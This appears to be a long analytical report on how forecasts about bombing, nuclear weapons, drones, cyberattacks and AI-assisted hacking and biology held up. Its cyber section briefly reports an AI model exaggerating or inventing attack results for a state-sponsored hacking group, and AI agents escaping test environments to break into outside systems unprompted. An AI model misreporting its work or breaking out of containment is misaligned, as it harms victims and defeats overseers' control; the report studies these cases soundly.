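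He had assumed that people would be in shelters. Earlier that morning, Hiroshima's sirens had sounded for a single weather plane, followed by the all-clear. When three more planes appeared, hardly anyone took cover, because serious raids had always involved many more planes. Thousands of schoolchildren were outdoors clearing firebreaks in case of incendiary raids like those that had burned other Japanese cities, and most of them died.

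The Hiroshima bomb killed between five and nine people per ton of TNT equivalent. That is up to about twice as many as a ton of high explosive killed in a large British city, but well below the British Air Staff's pre-war figure of nearly seventeen, which had also been far too high for the Blitz. The bigger change was in scale, because a single aircraft delivered more explosive power than the Germans dropped on London in all of 1940 and 1941.

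### Radiation and Castle Bravo

The planners largely left radiation out of their casualty estimates. Ramsey later explained that they expected anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose to be "killed with a brick first". The blast did kill most people at that range, but some survived it, often inside strong buildings, and died of radiation sickness over the following weeks. The US Strategic Bombing Survey attributed at least 15% to 20% of the deaths to radiation. When reports of the sickness came from Japan, Groves at first suspected propaganda.

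Knowledge of the radiation danger was available before the bomb was used. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that the radiation might kill people who entered the area days later. Oppenheimer told the government's advisory committee in May 1945 that neutrons would endanger life within a radius of at least two-thirds of a mile. The planners did not ask what would happen to people within that radius who survived the blast.

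Nine years later American weapon designers made a mistake about the physics. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, to yield the equivalent of about six million tons of TNT, but it yielded fifteen million. About 60% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. They expected only the rest, lithium-6, to produce tritium, which fuels the fusion reaction. But very fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and make tritium from it too.

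Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away, and the Americans took two days or more to evacuate them. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

### More nuclear states and nuclear war

After these surprises, forecasters understandably expected the worst, and many of their later forecasts were too high. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By the end of 1975 six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

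Kennedy had attached a condition, "unless we are successful", and was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. A partial ban followed within months, and in 1968 countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world promised not to build nuclear weapons. So his forecast may have been self-defeating. The best evidence is that in the 1970s the United States put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on it for protection, and both stopped their weapons programmes.

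Policy does not explain every case, though. Sweden had the scientists and industry to build a bomb but gave up the idea in the 1960s, largely because its own officers and politicians decided the money was better spent on other weapons. Forecasters had counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed most would want one. Their count was roughly right, but they overestimated how likely governments were to build one.

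Predictions of nuclear war were more clearly wrong. In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former government scientist, told American scientists it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most, by accident, folly or madness. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that, on current trends, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not. Neither happened, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

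How much this long peace tells us depends on which forecast it is meant to test. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and 77 years have passed since then. If the chance of nuclear war had been the same every year, the chance of getting through all 77 would be:

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

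Anyone who put the risk of nuclear war at 10% a year was almost certainly wrong, and Snow's certainty implied an even higher risk. But 1% a year fits the record fairly well, and at that rate a nuclear war within a lifetime would be more likely than not. The decades without one favour 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only two, so someone with other grounds for believing the higher figure has little reason to change their mind.

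The other grounds are mainly near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

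Sceptics such as the political scientist John Mueller reply that leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War and did not want to fight another. On this view, false alarms were never likely to start a war, because people kept looking for reasons not to believe them. A false alarm that somebody catches is evidence both that false alarms occur and that people catch them, so even a long list of near misses cannot settle the argument. It helps to ask how many other people could still have prevented a launch in each case. In 1983 Petrov's superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide to launch. On the submarine in 1962 the decision lay with a few tired men who had lost contact with Moscow.

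That makes the Cuban case much stronger evidence of luck. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. He was guessing, but if he was even roughly right, the danger was concentrated in a few bad weeks, and an average over 77 years hides it. In response to the crisis, the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, and the Americans fitted more of their weapons with coded locks. These measures probably reduced the danger afterwards, but they came too late to explain why nobody used nuclear weapons in October 1962.

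## Drones

By the time armed drones appeared, analysts had a century of failed weapon forecasts to learn from, and some deliberately applied the lesson of the bomber. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), whose title echoes Baldwin's claim that "the bomber will always get through", Calcara, Gilli and colleagues concluded that modern air defences could usually stop a drone. They were largely right about the large drones they studied, but they left out small drones, which by 2025 were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine.

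### The claims after Nagorno-Karabakh

In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. It won in 44 days and published videos of its drones hitting Armenian troops and vehicles. The best-known of these drones was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish aircraft with a twelve-metre wingspan. Commentators called the drones a "magic bullet" and speculated that the tank was obsolete. A German military institute concluded that Germany's own army would have had little chance against an enemy armed this way.

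In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues identified three claims behind the excitement about drones. The first was that drones could evade modern air defences, which would favour the attacker. The second was that they were cheap and simple enough to make weak countries a match for strong ones. The third was that they would let armies win without close combat.

The researchers found more ordinary reasons for Azerbaijan's victory. Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much on defence as Armenia. Most of Armenia's anti-aircraft missiles were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and many could not track small, slow aircraft or reach the height at which the TB2 flew. Azerbaijan also converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and sent them ahead as bait. A radar must transmit to search, so the Armenian radars that tracked the biplanes revealed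 their positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed them. Turkish jammers blinded many of the others.

Calcara and colleagues add that the drones lost much of their advantage once Armenia brought in newer missiles and jammers late in the war. This is the weakest part of their case, because Armenia shot down only two TB2s during the war. Their evidence on close combat is better. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and over cliffs to reach the city of Shusha, then fought the Armenians in its streets. Fog kept the drones out of the battle, and Armenia gave up once the city fell.

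### Radar, jamming and skill

Enthusiasts thought drones were hard to detect because they were small and flew low and slowly. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* examines each of these features in turn.

Small size hides a drone from radar less than it seems to, because detection range shrinks only with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Cutting the reflection by 99% shortens the range by only about two-thirds. A Russian early-warning radar can detect an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 square metres from 350 kilometres away, and one with a cross-section of 0.1 square metres from 120 kilometres. Simulations put large drones such as the American Reaper between 0.01 and 1 square metre, but they leave out the missiles and camera, which reflect a good deal.

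The Reaper cruises at about 300 kilometres an hour, and its missiles reach roughly ten kilometres. If a radar detected it at 120 kilometres, the defenders would have 22 minutes to shoot it down before it could fire at them. If it flew at 200 metres, the curve of the earth would hide it from a radar on the ground until it was about 80 kilometres away, leaving them 14 minutes. Radars on mountains, masts or aircraft would detect it sooner, and at that height it would also be within range of guns.

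Flying slowly helps drones evade radar, which filters out slow objects to avoid tracking birds and cars. But operators can change the filter, and modern computers can follow hundreds of objects at once.

A remotely piloted drone also needs a radio link, which the defenders can jam. An air force can overcome these defenses with jammers, decoys and reconnaissance, but it needs skilled people to coordinate them. It could also make the drone stealthier or harder to jam, but the drone would then cost almost as much as a conventional aircraft. Calcara and colleagues call this contest, in which each side tries to find the other while staying hidden, a "hider-finder competition". They concluded that it would favor rich, well-trained forces, as it had before drones.

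They accepted that large numbers of drones might overwhelm air defences, but argued that the defences were improving too. They cited Syria, where Russian-made systems disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020.

Their argument covered only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, although the Syrian figure included drones of different categories. The researchers excluded mini- and microdrones because short range and light payloads limited these drones to tactical effects at most.

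### Large drones in Ukraine

The TB2 did well for a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when it helped stop columns of armoured vehicles. Then the Russians organised their air defences, and they shot down eight or nine of Ukraine's roughly twenty TB2s in the first part of the war. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Ukrainian pilot who called the TB2s "almost useless" by that summer. Another pilot gave the Gray Eagle, a larger American drone, a 90% chance of being shot down.

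The sceptics were right about these aircraft, and the broader claim that drones had made air defences obsolete was wrong too. *The Evolution of Airpower*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine has been able to destroy the other's air defences, so neither controls the sky.

### Small drones at the front

The drones that changed the war were much smaller. The operator of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears video goggles and flies the drone, which carries a small explosive charge, into a soldier or vehicle. A simple one costs about $400. According to The Public's *Reuters analytics*, a French research institute estimates that drones caused less than 10% of losses in 2022 and about 80% in 2025. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that Latvian intelligence attributes 70% to 80% of deaths and injuries on both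 sides to drones. These estimates may rest on some of the same Ukrainian reports. Drones also film their strikes, which may make counts of their victims more complete than counts of artillery victims. Still, drones are the main cause of casualties unless the estimates are far too high.

Drones achieved this because there were so many of them. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington gives a lower 2025 figure of nearly three million for Ukraine, and about two million for Russia.

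Ukraine's defence ministry says that its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). If Ukraine used FPV drones at the rate it made them in 2025, it used between eight and twelve for each casualty. The true number of drones per casualty is probably higher, since the ministry has reason to exaggerate and production has probably grown. But even twenty drones would cost only about $8,000. Calcara and colleagues had asked whether a drone would get through. Most FPV drones probably hit nobody, but Ukraine and Russia could afford to lose them.

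The claim that drones had made tanks obsolete was premature in 2020 and based on the wrong kind of drone, but it has proved more accurate than sceptics expected. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander says that the tank battles of the early war are now all but impossible. His own tank has become a stationary gun. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia mainly uses armoured vehicles to carry infantry forward. Tanks still have uses, so they are not obsolete, but neither army can mass them for a breakthrough without drones finding them.

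Small drones have mostly helped the defender, because they hit anyone who moves in the open. The claim that drones favour the attacker was therefore wrong, in a way that neither side of the debate had predicted. The Latvian service thinks drones have made a strategic breakthrough less likely, and The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026. Drones have not replaced infantry. Russia kept attacking on foot, and it suffered its highest monthly losses of the war in October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*).

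Small drones have had strategic as well as tactical effects. In June 2025 Ukraine got around their short range by hiding them in trucks and launching them near Russian air bases, where they struck dozens of valuable aircraft.

T. X. Hammes, a retired American Marine officer, foresaw cheap drones in huge numbers, and had argued since 2014 that many small, cheap weapons would beat a few expensive ones. Calcara and colleagues cited him and replied that air defences would improve too. They had some reason to discount his view in 2022, when Ukraine was making only thousands of drones a year, and they acknowledged that their evidence was not definitive. Their advice that governments be cautious about shifting towards cheap and small platforms has held up less well than their analysis, because an army that waited would now lack the weapon that causes most of the casualties in Ukraine.

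### Long-range drones in Ukraine and the Gulf

The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, also falls below the 600-kilogram limit. It can fly a programmed route of a thousand miles or more before crashing into its target with a warhead of about 100 pounds. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower research centre, estimates its cost at $35,000.

Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, five times as many as the year before, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*. That averages 150 a day, about as many drones as the defences in Syria disabled in the whole period Calcara and colleagues cited. CSIS judges Ukraine's air defences mostly effective, but even if they stopped 90% of the drones, 15 a day would reach their targets.

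The Gulf states reported roughly that rate in 2026. Wouters (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, says that after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran fired more than 300 missiles and 2,300 drones at the Gulf states in twelve days, and that they intercepted about 90% of the total. The Mitchell Institute counts only about 1,000 drones in the first six weeks. But it also reports Iran could still launch 60 to 90 drone attacks a day at the end of that period, which fits the higher count better.

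The defence stopped about nine out of ten attackers, which is good by historical standards, but about 260 missiles and drones still got through. In the first days the attacks destroyed an early-warning radar in Qatar worth $1.1 billion and killed six Americans at a base in Kuwait. On 27 March a combined missile and drone attack destroyed an American E-3, a radar aircraft meant to detect low-flying drones, on the ground in Saudi Arabia.

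Iran had much less success against Israel in April 2024. It launched 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, and only a handful of the ballistic missiles got through. The sceptics' argument fits that night well, but it fits the 2026 attacks less well, which Iran kept up for weeks against many more targets.

Shooting down the drones was also expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as a Shahed. Wouters reports that the United States used 30% to 40% of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors in the first four days, and it also relied on these to stop ballistic missiles. Cheap drones let Iran do damage that its air force could not have done, though they did not make it a match for the United States. So the claim that drones help weaker countries was partly right, even though they had helped the richer side in Nagorno-Karabakh.

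Cheaper defences can reverse the attacker's cost advantage. Ukraine builds interceptor drones for $1,000 to $2,100 each, and the American military's Merops interceptor costs about $15,000. More than six months before the war with Iran, Ukraine offered the United States a plan for stopping Shaheds. The Americans turned it down, and sent 10,000 Merops interceptors to the region only after the attacks had begun. Reusable launchers can also save money. War on the Rocks' *Ghosts of the Road* (2025) compares a $2.85 million launcher firing $30,000 rockets with Shaheds at $50,000 each. If every rocket hits, the defender saves $20,000 per interception and recovers the launcher's cost after about 140.

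### How long countermeasures last

Ukraine's first FPV drones used ordinary radio links, and the Russians learned to jam them. The Ukrainians searched for gaps in the jamming, switched frequencies and added antennas. Both sides then began to steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them and is unaffected by radio jamming. Ukrainian military and industrial leaders say they need new defensive technology every few weeks, according to the Mitchell Institute. Software engineers work within two kilometres of the front to keep up. Skilled people still matter, as Calcara and colleagues said, but much of the skill now goes into redesigning drones.

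Long-range drones changed too. When Shaheds flew low, barriers around their targets reduced the damage and made the drones easier for gunners to hit. Russia responded by sending them in higher, with a steep final dive, which lowered Ukraine's interception rate but gave aircraft a better chance to catch them on the way. Russia also began fitting drones with Starlink satellite terminals in large numbers. The terminals extended the drones' range and were the main reason Russia could step up its strikes behind the front in January 2026, according to ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. An interception rate from one season, whether high or low, is therefore a poor forecast for the next.

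Simple obstacles have stayed effective longer than electronic ones. Both armies hang nets over roads, some made from old fishing gear, and these can stop a $500 drone however its operator steers it. Fog also still helps troops evade drones. On 13 November 2026, when Russian troops attacked under fog, Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 soldiers hit, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

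## Cyberattacks before and after capable AI

Small drones became very deadly in the war in Ukraine, but cyberattacks did much less than many people had expected. Warnings of a crippling digital attack go back at least to the 1990s. Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, gave the best-known one in October 2012.

### Panetta's warning

Panetta told business executives in New York that a hostile state or extremist group could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst case, the attackers would do several of these things at once, alongside a physical attack. He called the result a "cyber Pearl Harbor", according to the official transcript, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012).

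Panetta had some evidence. Two months earlier, a virus called Shamoon had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. He also said intruders had got into the control systems of American power, water and chemical plants. But wiping office computers does not show that an attacker can derail a train, and an intruder who gets into a control system still has to make it do something deadly. Panetta gave no probability or date, so no outcome could have proved him wrong. He was also urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, which gave him a reason to emphasize the worst case.

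Similar warnings were already common when *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collected them. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could shut down America with twenty people and a million dollars. A book published in 2010 imagined a cyberattack that wrecked or disrupted all of the country's infrastructure in fifteen minutes and killed thousands.

Lawson thought these writers were repeating the mistake of the air-power theorists, who had believed modern societies were so interdependent that a sudden attack would cause panic and collapse. He granted, for the sake of argument, that hackers could cut off the power, and asked what would happen then. In August 2003 an accidental blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but the highest death toll Lawson found was eleven.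 People in New York did not panic, and they directed the traffic themselves.

This is good evidence against panic but weaker evidence against serious harm, because two days without power in August are much easier to survive than several weeks in winter.

The historian Matthew Dallek drew a different lesson from air power in the Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power*. Early fantasies about bombing went far beyond what aircraft could do, but by 1945 the destruction of Tokyo and Hiroshima had matched some of the worst of them. Dallek expects cyberwar to catch up with the fantasies about it too, though he doubts that any single technology will decide a war. He is right that a weapon can perform poorly at first and improve later. But his forecast can't be proved wrong, because he says only that this will happen "at some point in the future".

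### NotPetya

The costliest cyberattack on record came in June 2017, when the Russian military released NotPetya, malicious software, as part of its campaign against Ukraine. It spread from a small Ukrainian software firm to some of the world's largest companies and paralysed their operations. The drug company Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccines from an American emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

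The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, and its estimate of $10 billion in damage is the figure usually cited. That estimate appears in a list of losses reproduced by Zinio, a digital magazine service. The six companies on the list lost about $2.3 billion between them, so the list does not itemise more than three-quarters of the total. An early count of companies' reported losses came to $1.2 billion, although the Council on Foreign Relations thought the real costs were probably much higher.

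Even the $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's damage only equals the top estimate for the 2003 blackout, which was an accident. NotPetya showed that a cyberattack could do enormous economic damage, but the recorded harm was mainly financial, and much of it fell on companies outside Ukraine, the country Russia was trying to weaken.

### The invasion of Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western observers expected all-out cyberattacks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025). American officials worried that the damage would spread around the world, as NotPetya's had. Two weeks before the invasion, the researchers Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk predicted instead that most attacks would be a nuisance with no effect on the course of the war.

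The invasion came close to testing Panetta's worst case, because Russia launched many cyberattacks at once and combined them with a physical attack. Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat an hour before Russian troops crossed the border. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections, according to *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022). In the first week, Russia also tried to destroy data at 22 Ukrainian organisations, by Microsoft's count. These attacks may have been part of the largest series of destructive cyberattacks until then.

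The surge soon ended. Microsoft detected about three destructive attacks a week over the next five weeks, and one a week by the middle of April. Russia was at times firing hundreds of missiles and thousands of artillery shells a week. Bateman concluded that the cyberattacks might have helped a little at the start but did negligible damage afterwards. He also found that physical weapons did at least a hundred times more damage to almost every kind of target.

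The difference between cyberattacks and physical strikes is clearest in the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In April 2022, Russian hackers tried to cut off electricity to between 1.5 and 2 million people, according to a Ukrainian official, but defenders stopped them. In November, after a series of missile and drone strikes, 4.5 million people had no power.

Some Western officials thought outsiders were underestimating Russia's hackers. Two NATO intelligence officials wrote in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success so far. Much of the disagreement is about the attack on Viasat's satellite network. A senior Ukrainian official first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", then said the army had used the network only as a backup. Bateman still thinks the attack may have hurt the defence of Kyiv, because Russia was jamming other communications at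 the same time. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) argues that it gave Russia little measurable advantage.

Ukraine has reasons to play down its losses, and the technology companies that helped defend it have reasons to praise their own work. Bateman therefore looked for confirmation from several independent sources. A few successful attacks on the army could remain secret, but a blackout affecting millions of people would be hard to hide.

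### Why the attacks did so little

Maschmeyer attributes the poor results to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Hackers who want a powerful effect usually need a long time to find a way in and prepare without being noticed. If they hurry, the effect tends to be weaker or harder to control. The Viasat attack probably took more than a year to prepare. Most of the other attacks in the first weeks of the war took at most a few weeks to prepare and did less damage. Russia also seems to have limited the damage by keeping its malware from spreading out of control the way NotPetya did.

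Two attacks on telephone and internet companies did better. In March 2022 an attack prepared in only a month cut off more than 80% of the customers of Ukrtelecom, a large internet provider, and in December 2023 another disrupted mobile service for millions of Kyivstar customers. The hackers avoided the usual trade-off partly through conventional espionage and conquest. The first attack relied on access taken from an employee in occupied territory, and the second probably also had help from inside the company.

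Repairs also limited the harm. Ukrtelecom restored most of its service by the next day, and organisations with backups could recover deleted data. Russia had trouble replacing what it used up, because its hackers could keep up an intense campaign for only a few weeks. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* adds that commanders are reluctant to rely on attacks with such uncertain effects.

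Missiles were a simpler way to attack Ukraine's power grid than hacking. In September 2022, hackers sabotaged part of the grid after about two months of preparation, using what they had learned from attacks in 2015 and 2016. Russia was bombarding the grid at the same time, and a Ukrainian official who investigated told Maschmeyer that it was unclear whether the hackers or the missiles had caused the outage.

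By 2026 Russia was mostly using hackers as spies. Ukrainian officials quoted in The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026) say intruders study which equipment missile strikes have destroyed, how fast repairs are going and where spare parts come from. One official explains that Russia finds missiles "a much easier way to destroy infrastructure". If this spying makes the missiles more effective, hacking still contributes to blackouts, though not in the way Panetta described.

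Good defence explains part of the result. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Ukrainian adaptability and Western technical help, as well as Russian rigidity. Maschmeyer sees a strong case that nearly ten years of Russian cyberattacks had trained Ukraine's defenders. A country without that experience or as many helpful allies might suffer more. But the Russians had also had years to study Ukrainian networks.

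### What AI models can do

AI could remove two of these limits. A model that finds security flaws quickly would shorten the preparation, and many copies of it could make up for a shortage of skilled hackers. Victims could still make repairs, and a country with plenty of missiles might still prefer to use them. But criminals do not have that alternative, and they usually want money rather than a military victory, so the war in Ukraine is a poor guide to what AI could do for them.

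In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected that only attackers with plenty of data, expertise and money would use AI in the most advanced ways, and that they were unlikely to do so before 2025.

Forecasts of the models' abilities soon proved too low. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that their hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, two models then substantially exceeded even that trend.

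Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports much of this. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

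Those tasks test skills separately, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also built a simulated company network. Breaking into it and taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about twenty hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, which included industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts on the first simulation and three of ten on the second.

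The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In September, OpenAI found that Astra, a newer model, could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which removed much of that doubt, at least for Astra.

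### Flaws found by defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

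A flaw that a defender finds has not yet hurt anyone, though these numbers are sometimes quoted as evidence of danger. To do harm with it, an attacker must also find it, work out how to use it, and reach a valuable system before the owner installs a fix. The discovery makes people safer if the owner installs the fix quickly.

Anthropic sells AI models, so its count of flaws needs checking. In a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious.

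Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. The number was low partly because the project had just begun, and developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

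The same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and who benefits more depends largely on how quickly defenders install fixes. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually but considers the period before then risky, because models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. It warned that if a company released an equally capable model without strong safeguards, almost anyone would soon be able to exploit flawed software cheaply and easily.

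### Recorded attacks

Attackers are using AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, but its reported results were sometimes exaggerated or made up, so people still had to check them.

A year later, Google's threat researchers described an AI system that built and ran an attack in under six hours and stole thousands of logins with almost no human involvement (IBTimes UK, *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*, 2026). In the same month, India's national cybersecurity agency warned that AI-assisted attacks were causing unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Experts interviewed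 by Fortune link a growing wave of attacks to powerful new models, and *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters". AI agents have also left test environments and broken into outside systems with no criminal directing them. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports a severe case.

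The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) keeps a list of published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| Attacks in which AI did some or all of the hacking itself | 0 | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Share of the total | 0% | 0% | 16% | 45% |

The rise is steep, but some of it may come from better reporting. Security companies now look for signs of AI, and journalists are keen to write about it. Only 146 of the 289 attacks on the list have evidence rated as confirmed, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. But many victims never report an attack, and investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

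The change in the second row is harder to explain by extra publicity. Reports of AI doing the hacking rose sixfold from 2025 to 2026, while reports of attackers using it for minor help rose only from 67 to 98. If journalists had simply become more interested in AI, reports of minor help should have multiplied too. The most likely explanation is that the models became good enough to do the hacking.

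A count of attacks does not measure their damage. Stealing thousands of logins may lead to large losses or none, depending on what the thieves do with them and how soon the owners change their passwords. Nobody has reliable figures for how much money victims have lost to AI-enabled attacks, or how much of it the same criminals would have stolen without AI. No AI-enabled attack reported by early December 2026 appears to have done damage on the scale of NotPetya, let alone caused the deaths Panetta warned of.

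### Whether the warnings were right

The evidence supports the warnings about what AI models would be able to do and the forecast that attackers would use them more. It does not yet show the severe harm that some people expected, but it is too early to say they were wrong.

Very costly attacks are rare, so a few months without one is weak evidence about whether AI has made them more common. Suppose that without AI an attack like NotPetya would happen once a decade on average. The chance of seeing none in the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would be about 94%, or about 51% if AI had made such attacks ten times as common. The absence of such an attack therefore favours "no effect" over "ten times as common" by less than two to one. Attackers have also had less than eight months with models this capable, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI released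 Astra only in September.

The warnings may also prevent the attacks they predicted, since defenders had spent months fixing flaws by the time OpenAI released Astra. Researchers could test this by comparing break-ins through software that defenders had searched for flaws with AI and break-ins through similar software that they had not.

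## AI help with biological weapons

In biology, researchers have compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, and asked forecasters beforehand what would happen, so the forecasts can be checked against results. Experts expected AI to take years to match specialists on a virology test, but it took months. They also expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

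### A test passed years early

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and even specialists average only about 22% on it. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most thought this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A year later, Anthropic reported a score of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

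The institute also asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched the top team by early 2026. o3 met that condition almost a year before the deadline, so by the experts' own estimates the risk was five times their starting figure.

Some months after o3's result, the institute surveyed 77 people for a second study. Their median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Most of them had not taken part in the first study, and some may not have heard about o3.

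The first group, who thought a pass was years away, had probably pictured a far more capable AI than o3. They treated a pass as a sign of general danger, but o3 passed the test without the other abilities they associated with passing.

As with nuclear war, a decade without the forecast event would do little to show which estimate was better. The chance of such a decade is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. To learn anything sooner, researchers had to test a smaller step in the threat model.

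### The Active Site trial

One such step is the laboratory work, which a beginner may or may not be able to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, began in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

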